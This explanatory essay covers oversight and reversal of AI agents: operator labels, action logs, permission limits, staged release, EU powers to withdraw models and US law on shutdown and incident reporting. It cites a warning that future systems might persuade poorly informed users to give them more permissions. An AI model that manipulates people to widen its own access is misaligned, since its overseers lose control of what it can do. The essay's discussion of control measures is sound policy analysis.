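Identification means that an agent's messages and actions carry a label naming whoever operates it. If OpenAI's agents had carried one, the moderators of the German wiki could have complained to the company in June. But labels are easy to leave off, especially for people who run open-weight models. Websites could refuse unlabelled agents only if they could tell them apart from people. Logs can help people correct an agent's mistakes. If the hospital's agent misreads a stock count, the buyers can use a log of its actions to find every resulting order and cancel those that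 haven't left the warehouse. However, a log of drug orders can also reveal patients' illnesses.

Stix and colleagues divide an agent's permissions into what it can reach and what it may do there. A connection to the drug supplier lets the agent order drugs, and a limit of €2,000 per order restricts how it may use that connection. They advise people to ask whether the task requires the connection, and then to list the harm each possible action could do. They also warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more permissions. Restricting agents takes up people's time, since a careful check of the hospital's unusual orders would take a buyer more than four hours a day.

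Staged release works like the health service's trial in a tenth of its hospitals. A regulator may have trouble judging when to allow the next stage, because developers usually know more about their systems and have little reason to reveal bad news. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a firm limit on experiments can give the best guaranteed result in the worst case. Whoever runs a trial should also decide beforehand what result would end it. Otherwise each stage tends to lead to the next, and the trial becomes a slow version of full release. A developer can't stage the release of open weights, since the first download may be permanent.

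### Legal powers to withdraw or stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power to force a model's withdrawal. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask for smaller changes before taking those steps. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

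This power preserves the lowest level of reversal, which is withdrawing one model. Firms that built on the model would bear most of the burden, since they would have to test a replacement at short notice. The power wouldn't reach copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Also, a travel company that lost one model would probably switch to another.

The AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to let the person in charge interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt. This requirement was not in force by late 2026. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. Even then, the requirement probably won't cover an agent that only books flights or orders gowns. A stop button also wouldn't solve the hospital's problem,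 because stopping the agent would stop the deliveries too.

American law requires less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, including some losses of control, but it doesn't require an off switch. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Amodei wants the federal government to have the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails independent tests. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. It would not cover job losses or the decline of skills. The US government has already restricted one model, Fable 5, and forced it offline without such a law.

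Few laws protect the ability to do a task without agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, comes closest. It requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports an important function. A bank may plan either to bring the work back in-house or to move it to another supplier, so it can obey the law by naming a second company that sells agents, without employing anyone who could do the work.
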